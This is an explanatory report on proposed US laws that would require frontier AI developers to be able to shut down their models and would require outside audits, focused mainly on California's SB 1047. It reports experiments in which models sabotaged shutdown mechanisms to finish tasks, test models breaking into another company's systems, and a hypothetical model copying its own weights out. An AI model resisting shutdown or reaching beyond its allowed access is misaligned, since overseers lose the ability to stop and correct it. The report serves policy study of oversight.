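# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers' ability to shut down their models: the proposed laws and what auditors could check

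## What shutting down a frontier model involves, and what an audit is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed two safeguards against the harm these models might do. The first is a duty on developers to be able to shut their models down, and the second is a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety practices using information that the public cannot see. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, contained both. Most later laws and bills included only one, so few of them would have an outsider check whether a developer can shut its models down.

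### What a model is and where it runs

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, thousands of specialised processors adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model does its tasks well. Inference means running the model to produce outputs. When someone asks a chatbot a question, for example, a server that holds a copy of the weights calculates the answer. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once. Because weights are data, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. People also alter copies, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples and can specialise a model or remove its restraints. A derivative is any copy of a model, whether unmodified, fine-tuned or combined with other software.

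Training and inference can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, the model produces outputs and may use software tools while its weights are still changing. It can therefore affect other computers before its developer releases it to anyone.

Some copies run in the developer's own data centres, and many run on machines that belong to cloud companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available in data-centre regions in Virginia and Stockholm, and on a second AWS platform serving customers in the Americas, Europe and Asia Pacific (Yun, 2026). It offered a later version, Fable 5.1, in its separate cloud for US government work, and described safeguards that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control (AWS, 2026). Controlling the data does not mean holding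 the model's weights, but each arrangement of this kind adds systems that a shutdown has to reach.

A developer can't shut down copies of its model on computers it doesn't control, including any stolen copies. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which the models "cannot be contained", according to the think tank CFG's *Beyond the binary*. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only models that remained under the developer's control, which exempted most open-source models, according to the campaign group Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047*.

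Somebody else may still be able to stop those copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised computing clusters that most people cannot afford, so a government could intervene at the cluster. It could not do so if the model ran over a peer-to-peer network of scattered machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutdown is technically fairly straightforward while a system stays in data centres, but that tracking down copies on home computers or hijacked machines could be "effectively impossible".

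### What a shutdown can stop

The narrowest stop cuts off a single account. The developer, or the cloud company that sells access, revokes the customer's credentials, and further requests fail. The technology for this control is well established. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at inference, and found that fifteen already relied on technology in commercial use. However, the rating assumes a cooperative host and a user of low or moderate capability. A determined abuser can spread requests over many false accounts.

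Ending all user access is a bigger step and requires more companies to take part. After the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Anthropic disabled both for every customer while its other models kept running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not do all of this alone, and it asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

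A model may keep running after customers lose access, because the developer's researchers and automated tests can still use it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, lists stopping inference and terminating user access as separate capabilities. Stopping all inference requires halting every server process that holds the model. The developer and cloud companies can do this, each on the machines it operates. One blunter option is for a data centre's operator to cut the power, but Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that this may corrupt the logs investigators would later use to reconstruct events.

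Stopping a training run is the job of the developer or whoever operates the computing cluster. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. This is good evidence that a developer can pause training, but OpenAI chose the timing, so it shows little about how fast a developer could do so in an emergency.

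Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. It is also harder to stop all at once, because it consists of many separate jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra, an unreleased model, were still paused. Only OpenAI could make most of those decisions.

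The last layer lies partly outside the developer's systems. An AI agent is a model joined to an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. For example, when the model outputs a request to send an email, the program, which holds the account password, sends it. That program usually runs on a server belonging to a customer or a cloud company. If the developer stops the model, Perez explains, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. A customer who stops the program leaves the model running for everyone else. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has ordered a thousand chairs and started a job on a supplier's server. Switching off the model cancels neither, so the firm has to cancel the order and the supplier has to stop the job, and each needs to know about the action it has to undo.

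### Stopping a model without deleting it

A model's weights remain in storage after it is stopped, and whoever controls them can load them onto a server and run the model again. Developers have reasons to keep the weights. For example, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make retired models available again.

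Deletion would be more final, if it reached every backup and every copy on partners' machines, but it would also destroy evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a developer that receives a government order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of its operation. Investigators could then study what went wrong, and the developer could restore the service if the order proved mistaken. But the shutdown lasts only as long as the people who hold the weights keep the model off and prevent their theft.

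### Means, decision and consequences

The phrase "kill switch" combines three separate questions: whether the means to stop the model exist, who decides to use them and on what evidence, and whether the people who depend on the model can cope with the loss of service.

The means of shutting down a model have to work even if the model acts against them. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a separate benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, the corresponding rate of misbehaviour was about 16%. Both figures depend heavily on the set-up, and neither is an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are reason enough to put the control where the model cannot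 alter it. Revoking a credential or severing a connection works whatever text the model produces, provided the agent cannot restore its access.

Having a working way to shut something down does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and lay trapped for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked emergency button without pressing it. He died ten days later. With AI, the obstacle is more often a dispute over authority. In June 2026 Anthropic clearly could cut off access to its models, and the dispute was over whether the government should be able to order it to do so, and on what proof.

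Some rough data suggest that the two gaps occur in different places. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. The incidents range from deepfakes to vehicles, so they don't indicate how often frontier developers would fail. But they show why a law that requires a switch can miss the larger problem when that problem is legal or institutional, and why a law that addresses only authority and procedures can miss it when it is technical.

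Stopping a model abruptly can also cause harm. Engineers shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order because a sudden halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. A hospital or bank that has built its work around one model may also need to stop using it gradually. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and consider measures short of a full stop, such as slowing the model or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. An auditor working at the developer's offices can learn only part of what a shutdown would disrupt, since most of the operations that depend on the model are run by customers.

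### What an audit is

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who want such audits to become routine, define the terms most carefully in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. In a frontier AI audit, an independent third party does both, using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards.

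A model evaluation, as the term is usually used, is much narrower than an audit. Testers give a model tasks and record what it does, for example whether it can find flaws in software. The results may show that a shutdown would someday be needed, but not whether the engineer on duty overnight has the credentials to carry one out.

A government inspection is carried out by officials who can compel testimony and impose penalties, whereas a private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides. Confusingly, the AI Kill Switch Act uses "audit" for something officials do. Once the government has ordered a shutdown and the developer has confirmed that it complied, the Secretary must verify this by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". This verification covers a single shutdown after the fact and doesn't include regular visits beforehand to see whether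 the switch works.

A developer's own confirmation that it can shut down its models is a certification. The developer's staff know the systems better than an outside auditor does, but they work for a company that loses money when a model is off or a release is late. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outside auditor has less of a conflict of interest, but still has some, especially if the developer pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

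Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Depth matters for shutdown because an auditor who trusts the developer's list of running copies will miss any copy the list omits.

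An auditor also needs a standard to check against. Developers' safety frameworks describe how they assess and limit severe risks. Perez examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework could therefore complete the audit without asking about shutdown.

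### Design tests and operating tests

Auditors can test a control in two ways: a design test and an operating test. In a design test of a fire alarm, for example, an inspector studies the plans to judge whether the alarm would work if everyone installed and used it as described. The inspector checks whether every room has a detector, whether people can hear the siren behind a closed door, and whether the system has a battery in case the power fails. In an operating test, the inspector checks how the alarm performs in practice by holding smoke under a detector and listening for the siren, or by reading the records of the past year's drills and any real fires.

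A building can pass either test and fail the other. The plans can be excellent even though the batteries are dead, and the siren can work in the corridor where the inspector tried it even though the plans left out the basement.

In a design test, an auditor would check whether the shutdown procedure covers every place where copies of the model run and names someone with the authority to use it. In an operating test, the auditor would look for evidence that the procedure has worked, either in records of a real shutdown or in a witnessed test, which the auditor watches and records. A witnessed test can be as small as cutting off one test account, which disturbs nobody but doesn't show whether the developer could withdraw the model from every cloud region at once.

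### Which laws and bills require what

After the veto of SB 1047, California enacted the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, which requires disclosure but leaves out SB 1047's shutdown and audit duties. Illinois and members of Congress have since each taken up one of those duties, and in September 2026 California began considering both again.

| Law or bill | Requires shutdown capability | Requires an outside audit |
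|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | Yes | No |
| California, since September 2026 | Under consideration | Under consideration |

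## The shutdown duty and the annual audit in California's SB 1047

Section 22603 of SB 1047 contained both the shutdown duty and the audit. It would have required auditors to check compliance with "the requirements of this section", which included the developer's ability to shut down its models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2024), and the Senate approved the final version a day later. The governor then vetoed the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

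### Which models the bill covered

The bill was meant to prevent critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

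Both conditions had to hold, so which models the bill covered depended on the price of computing. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, the same run would cost $50 million, and a developer could use up to 2×10^26 operations without being covered. For fine-tuning, the dollar threshold would become the binding limit once the price dropped below about 33 cents.

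From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, could change the thresholds for the number of computing operations. Only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted in its June analysis of the bill. The committee put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, and warned that legislators might have to revise the cost figure if models of that size became cheap and proved dangerous.

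### What the developer had to be able to stop

Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of a covered model and all derivatives controlled by a developer. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that this left out copies that other people run from published weights.

It is less clear whether the shutdown duty covered copies on a cloud company's machines, because the bill never defined control. A developer that rents servers and runs its own model on them plainly controls the model. But where a cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it, as AWS does with Anthropic's models, the developer may have to ask that company to withdraw it, which may not amount to control. The bill as introduced expressly covered at least the rented machines, including computers and storage devices "remotely provided by agreement",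 but the enrolled text dropped those words.

The definition of a derivative also has an odd gap. It covers unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, but it covers fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy that the developer fine-tuned for $50,000. Yet light fine-tuning can matter a good deal. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples.

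A developer would probably not have escaped the shutdown duty this way. The fine-tuned copy still depends on a training run of more than 10^26 operations, so it is arguably a covered model itself. Most copies in commercial use are also combined with other software, and the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally. The gap looks like a side effect of a late amendment, because the June version of the clause had no cost condition.

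### When the duty began and when a developer would use the switch

The developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began the initial training of a covered model. The early deadline makes sense because a model can affect other computers during training. It also meant that the developer had to design the shutdown before it knew the model's abilities.

The shutdown clause did not include the word "reasonable", although the neighbouring clause on cybersecurity called for "reasonable" protections and several other clauses called for "reasonable care". On its face, a developer that made an honest and competent effort to build a shutdown capability would still have been in breach if the capability didn't work. The only exception was where the duty would strictly conflict with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity.

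The bill left the decision to use the switch largely to the developer. Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, that described in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The bill listed no conditions of its own, but the developer had to implement its protocol as written. If the protocol promised a shutdown whenever a model copied its own weights to an outside server, and the model did so, leaving it running would have breached the law. This gave developers a reason to write narrow conditions.

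Another clause could have forced a partial stop regardless of the protocol. It would have barred a developer from using a covered model, or making it available to others, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, except when the use was exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would therefore have had to withdraw the model from its customers, but could have kept testing it internally.

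The bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This precaution is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with acting "promptly". A developer that has never recorded which hospitals or power companies depend on its model can't weigh the disruption quickly, and the bill did not require it to make such a record in advance.

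### What the duty left open

The bill set no time limit for a shutdown, required no drill, and gave no standard for judging whether a test had succeeded.

The bill does not define "promptly." Suppose a developer can cut off all its customers in ten minutes but needs four days to find and stop every research job that uses the model. The developer might argue that four days is prompt for a system of that size. An auditor might disagree, but the bill gives no time limit to cite.

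The bill required developers to reevaluate their procedures and capabilities every year, but they could have done this without testing a shutdown. Developers had to record tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but they didn't have to keep comparable records of shutdown tests. They also had to report certain incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including critical failures of technical or administrative controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. This might have covered a failed attempt to stop a model in an emergency, but by then an auditor's warning would have come too late to be useful.

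The omissions were at least partly deliberate. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists full shutdowns among the matters for which the bill does not prescribe specific methods. One argument for this is that developers' systems differ. A one-hour limit might be too long for a model that is attacking other computers and too short for one that a hospital is using. The Government Operations Agency could also have added details in the guidance it had to issue every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027. But developers only had to consider this guidance, so a time limit in it would not have bound them.

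In practice, the auditor would have judged the developer mainly against the developer's own protocol. The bill required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had met them. For example, an auditor could have checked a promise to stop all inference within an hour, whereas a promise to act as fast as practicable would arguably have lacked the required detail. Whether that failure was reported would have depended on the auditor's willingness to press the point.

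### The annual audit

From 1 January 2026, section 22603(e) required every developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor each year. The auditor had to follow best practices for auditors and write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply with section 22603
- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had designated and empowered senior staff to ensure compliance
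- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls bears directly on shutdown, since it could show whether anyone on duty had the authority to order one.

The bill required developers to give the auditor access to unredacted materials as necessary for the audit. This would certainly have covered the written shutdown procedure, and probably the logs of any past shutdown. But the bill gave auditors no express right to question staff, inspect live systems or watch a shutdown. An auditor could still have asked to witness a test and reported a refusal, but a developer that preferred a design test could have replied that the bill required nothing more.

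The bill would have required the developer to publish the report and send it to the Attorney General, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. Details of how to shut down a model, and of the places a shutdown can't reach, might well have qualified for redaction, so the public might have learned that the auditor found a fault but not what it was. The Attorney General could have obtained the full report on request, but that copy would have been exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. The developer would have had to keep a full copy for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years.

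The developer also had to send the Attorney General its own statement of compliance every year, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and any testing done. An officer who had read the shutdown procedure but never seen it carried out would have had no drill to report as testing, so the requirement gave developers a modest incentive to run one.

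The annual statement was due only while the model or a derivative remained in, or available for, commercial or public use. The audit clause had no such condition, so it also applied to developers whose covered models were still in training. This was one of the audit's strengths, since outsiders otherwise see little of that stage.

However, the audit did not have to come before training or release. A developer could have started training in February, released the model in August and received its first audit report in December. It would have needed the shutdown capability from February, but the Attorney General might have had no assurance of it until September, when the officer's first statement was due, within 30 days of release. That statement might have been the only assurance until December.

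### A year without audit rules, and two wrong references

The bill left the detailed rules for auditors to the Government Operations Agency. The agency had until 1 January 2027, a year after audits were due to begin, to issue binding requirements to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have started work only in January 2026, had to approve the rules before they took effect.

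In the first year, auditors would therefore have had only "best practices" to follow, in a field with almost no experience to base them on. No state body would have approved the auditors, and the bill did not specify what financial ties between an auditor and a developer were acceptable. The first reports could have varied a lot, particularly on shutdown, because the duty itself was also vague.

The enrolled text also contains two wrong cross-references in its provisions on auditors. In one, section 22603(e)(2) required audits to be consistent with the rules issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, but subdivision (d) covers the computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). A court would very likely have corrected this, because subdivision (e) refers to the audits by the right number.

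The other mistake is in the penalties in section 22606(a)(3), which penalised auditors for violating paragraph (6) of the audit clause. That paragraph covers publication, which is the developer's job. The ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report is in paragraph (7). The mistake probably wouldn't have protected a dishonest auditor, since the same sentence also penalised auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated any other paragraph.

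The amount of the fine is less certain. The bill capped it at $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", the section on cloud operators, and gave no separate figure for an auditor's first violation. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives $50,000 for auditors as well, so the cap was presumably meant to cover them.

Each cross-reference is off by one, which suggests that someone added a provision without updating the numbering. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that both mistakes were already in the text of 22 August. Neither was fatal, but both are signs that legislators put the audit provisions together quickly.

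### The cloud operators' own shutdown duty

Section 22604 imposed a separate shutdown duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. The duty covered clusters that had data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

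When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have written policies and procedures to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and implement the capability to promptly shut down any resources training or operating models under the customer's control. This gave the state a second way to stop a model if the developer could not or would not.

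Auditors would not have checked the cloud operators' ability to carry out a shutdown, because the audit covered compliance with section 22603 and the operators' duty is in section 22604. An auditor examining a developer might have asked how its cloud company would help in a shutdown, but the bill did not require the cloud company to answer. The Attorney General could have demanded the operator's records, including its policies and procedures, to see whether a plan existed, but the records would not have shown whether it worked.

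The two duties also did not clearly cover every copy of a model. The developer had to be able to stop models it controlled, and the cloud operator had to be able to stop models its customer controlled. If a cloud company hosts a model itself and sells access to thousands of businesses, the businesses don't control that copy, and the developer may not either. The cloud company is best placed to stop that copy, but neither clause clearly required it to be able to do so.

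### Penalties for a missing switch

For most violations by a developer, the bill capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. Covered models had to cost more than $100 million, so the lowest caps were roughly $10 million and $30 million.

These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If an auditor had found in 2026 that a developer could not stop the copies of its model in one research cluster, the developer would have been in breach of section 22603. But if no harm had yet occurred, the Attorney General would have had to show an imminent risk or threat to obtain a penalty. The case for imminent risk would have been strong if the model had already broken out of a test environment, and weak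 if it had behaved normally for a year. The Attorney General could not have recovered damages either, because there was no harm to compensate.

The main remaining remedy was an injunction, a court order to build the missing switch or stop using the model until it existed. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". The Attorney General could also have asked a court to declare that the developer was breaking the law, and could have sought legal costs.

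The developer's legal position would have changed once someone was harmed. If a model damaged other companies' systems for six hours, and a working switch would have stopped it within the first hour, the Attorney General could have argued that the lack of a working switch caused the other five hours of damage. The audit report would have been important evidence, because it could have shown that the developer had known about the fault for months. The prospect of a large penalty would therefore have given developers some reason to fix what auditors found, even though the finding alone carried no penalty.

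The bill did not require audits of cloud operators, but it allowed fines for an operator that lacked the required shutdown capability, even if no harm had occurred. The fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. The bill did require audits of developers, but a developer that lacked a shutdown capability could not be fined until its absence became dangerous.

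### How the drafts changed

SB 1047 included the shutdown duty from the beginning, but legislators added the mandatory audit four months later. Three versions of the bill show most of the changes.

| | February 2024, as introduced | June 2024, as the Assembly committee proposed | August 2024, as enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under the shutdown duty | Covered models that the developer had not found safe | All covered models | All covered models |
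| Copies to stop | All copies in a person's custody, control or possession | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | The model and derivatives, where the developer controls them |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly report, from 2026 |
| Officer's confirmation goes to | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
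| Penalty requires harm or imminent risk | No | No | Yes |

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) relied mostly on developers to assess and certify themselves. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so made a "positive safety determination" and did not need a shutdown capability. Otherwise, the developer needed what the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) called a "kill switch", and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The division would also accredit outside bodies to certify developers' practices, but developers did not have to use them.

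By June, the exemption was called the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, when they could only find out by training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. This extended the shutdown duty to every covered model.

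The same amendments also narrowed the duty in response to developers who publish their weights. These developers had feared that they would have to build a switch into the model or be held responsible for copies they no longer controlled. An earlier attempt to reassure them had excluded models released under certain kinds of licence, in language the Chamber of Commerce called unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The committee replaced that exclusion with a simpler test of whether the developer controls the derivative. It explained that developers could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that models people download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

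The June wording still had two weaknesses. It applied the control test to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. It also defined a full shutdown as the end of "any of" the items on its list, which the European Audiovisual Observatory summarised as a choice among three alternatives. A developer that could stop a training run, but not the copies serving its customers, might have claimed to meet the definition. The text of 22 August corrected both weaknesses, and both houses passed that definition.

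The committee also made outside audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. An auditor dissatisfied with the shutdown capability could have held up a release by refusing the certificate. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the requirement as an annual certification by a third-party auditor. By late August, the final bill instead required an annual report, which could record a failure but could not block a model's use or release.

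Amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August produced most of the rest of the final text. They abolished the Frontier Model Division after complaints about overhead, and also dropped the accreditation of auditors, which had been the division's job. In exchange, they made the rules for auditors binding and set penalties for auditors who lied in their reports. Officers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, although Calvin noted that existing law on false documents still applied to their statements.

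The August amendments also reversed the conditions on enforcement. In the original bill, a court could order a developer to change its conduct or delete its model only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but it could impose the financial penalty without either. The amendments moved this condition to the penalty and left injunctions to California's general rules. Calvin presented the change as a response to worries about premature enforcement. It made the penalty less useful for enforcing the shutdown duty, because the lack of a shutdown switch does no harm until someone needs to use one.

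By 22 August, the start of the audits had also moved from 2028 to 2026, a change not in Calvin's list. The earlier date would have brought in outside auditors two years sooner, but it would also have left the first year of audits without binding rules. With the 2028 date, the agency's rules would have been ready a year before the first audit.

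## Objections to the SB 1047 provisions, the replies and the veto

Many of the best-known objections to SB 1047 concerned drafts that the legislature later changed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener on 2 August 2024. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published her criticism on 6 August, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, wrote on 7 August. Wiener announced his main amendments on 15 August, so some objections that were fair when they were made do not apply to the final text.

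The developers that would have had to build the shutdown capability said little about it. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill in return for a long list of amendments, none of which changed the wording of the developer's shutdown duty. Two of them would have weakened the bill's shutdown requirements indirectly. One would have limited pre-harm enforcement to a few matters, such as false statements and imminent catastrophic risks. The other would have removed the whole section on cloud operators, which contained their separate shutdown duty. OpenAI (2024) did not mention shutdown or audits in its 21 August letter opposing the bill. Meta backed the AI Alliance, an industry group that opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

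### Copies that a developer cannot recall

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. She expected it to hurt students and academic researchers too, since they rely on published models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared companies like Meta would stop publishing their models, leaving small firms with nothing to build on.

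Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the legal case against the shutdown duty. Wiener had told the firm that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm replied that in the draft then in print, the words about control qualified only derivatives, so a developer had to be able to shut down the covered model itself wherever it ran. On that reading, a developer that published its weights would have been in breach as soon as someone downloaded them. The firm read the clause correctly, but its conclusion was doubtful even then, because the June amendments had defined an unmodified copy as a derivative. The duty therefore arguably didn't cover a downloaded copy that the developer didn't control.

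The final text removed the doubt by applying the control test to the model as well. Bengio (2024) welcomed this limit as a way to make compliance possible for open-source developers in *Yoshua Bengio*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, gave Li much the same answer about copies outside the developer's control. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was one of the bill's most prominent scientific supporters, along with Geoffrey Hinton, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the bill's backers in July.

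Suppose a developer spent $150 million on computing power to train a model and then published the weights. SB 1047 would have required the developer to have a way to stop the training run and, after publication, the copies on its own servers. It would not have required a way to stop the copies that universities and startups had downloaded. Nobody could have deleted those copies remotely, so Li's objection to the switch does not apply to the final text.

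Other clauses would still have made publishing the weights legally risky. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his commentary *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer remained responsible for copies that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although the gap in the definition of a derivative made this less certain. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley considered compliance a significant burden for open-source companies even after the amendments, because they can't track what others change.

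Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open-source work, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. The disagreement is about whether a developer should have to be more cautious before a release that it can't reverse. Bengio thought so, and pointed to an open-source model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms, and that nobody could take back. Lofgren disagreed in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended monitoring the risks of published weights for now instead of restricting them.

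Both sides accept that developers can't recall weights once they are published. Their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the models are, which a shutdown duty can't settle. The bill never took effect, so there has been no test of whether it would have deterred developers from publishing weights.

### Customers who lose the model

Lofgren also objected that "no entrepreneur would want to build a product" around a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Developers can already turn off models that run on their own servers. A company that uses such a model loses the service when the developer retires the model, closes the company's account or goes bankrupt. Businesses still build on hosted models, and usually manage the risk with contracts and alternative suppliers. The bill would have required developers to be able to stop a model promptly, but it would not have given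 them a new right to cut off customers.

Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the argument, warning that startups might suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General obtained an order to shut it down. The August draft allowed a court to order a model's full shutdown or deletion. Anthropic called deletion an extreme remedy, since it could destroy an asset that took enormous time and resources to create. It proposed "full securing" instead, in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and keep those under high security.

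The final text did not mention deletion or shutdown as a remedy, but it allowed injunctions in general terms, so a court could still have ordered a developer to stop running a model. In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred was narrower than before but still open to overreach. The objection therefore holds in part, although the risk to customers came from the enforcement powers. A working shutdown switch would only have helped a developer carry out an order faster.

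In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer after a federal directive. This strengthened the worry that customers could suddenly lose access, but it also weakened the case against a shutdown duty in particular, because customers lost access without such a duty.

A sudden stop could also harm people who have never heard of the model, such as patients at a hospital that uses it. The June text did not mention this danger. The final text required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but the concession was narrow because the bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A developer would not have had to consider a payroll service whose loss left thousands of people unpaid for a week, or a power company in Nevada unless its failure would also badly affect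 California. The objection supports planning for a stop, including backup services and advance notice where time allows, but not going without a means to stop, because a model that is attacking a hospital's computers can do more harm than its absence.

### Vague wording and the danger of sabotage

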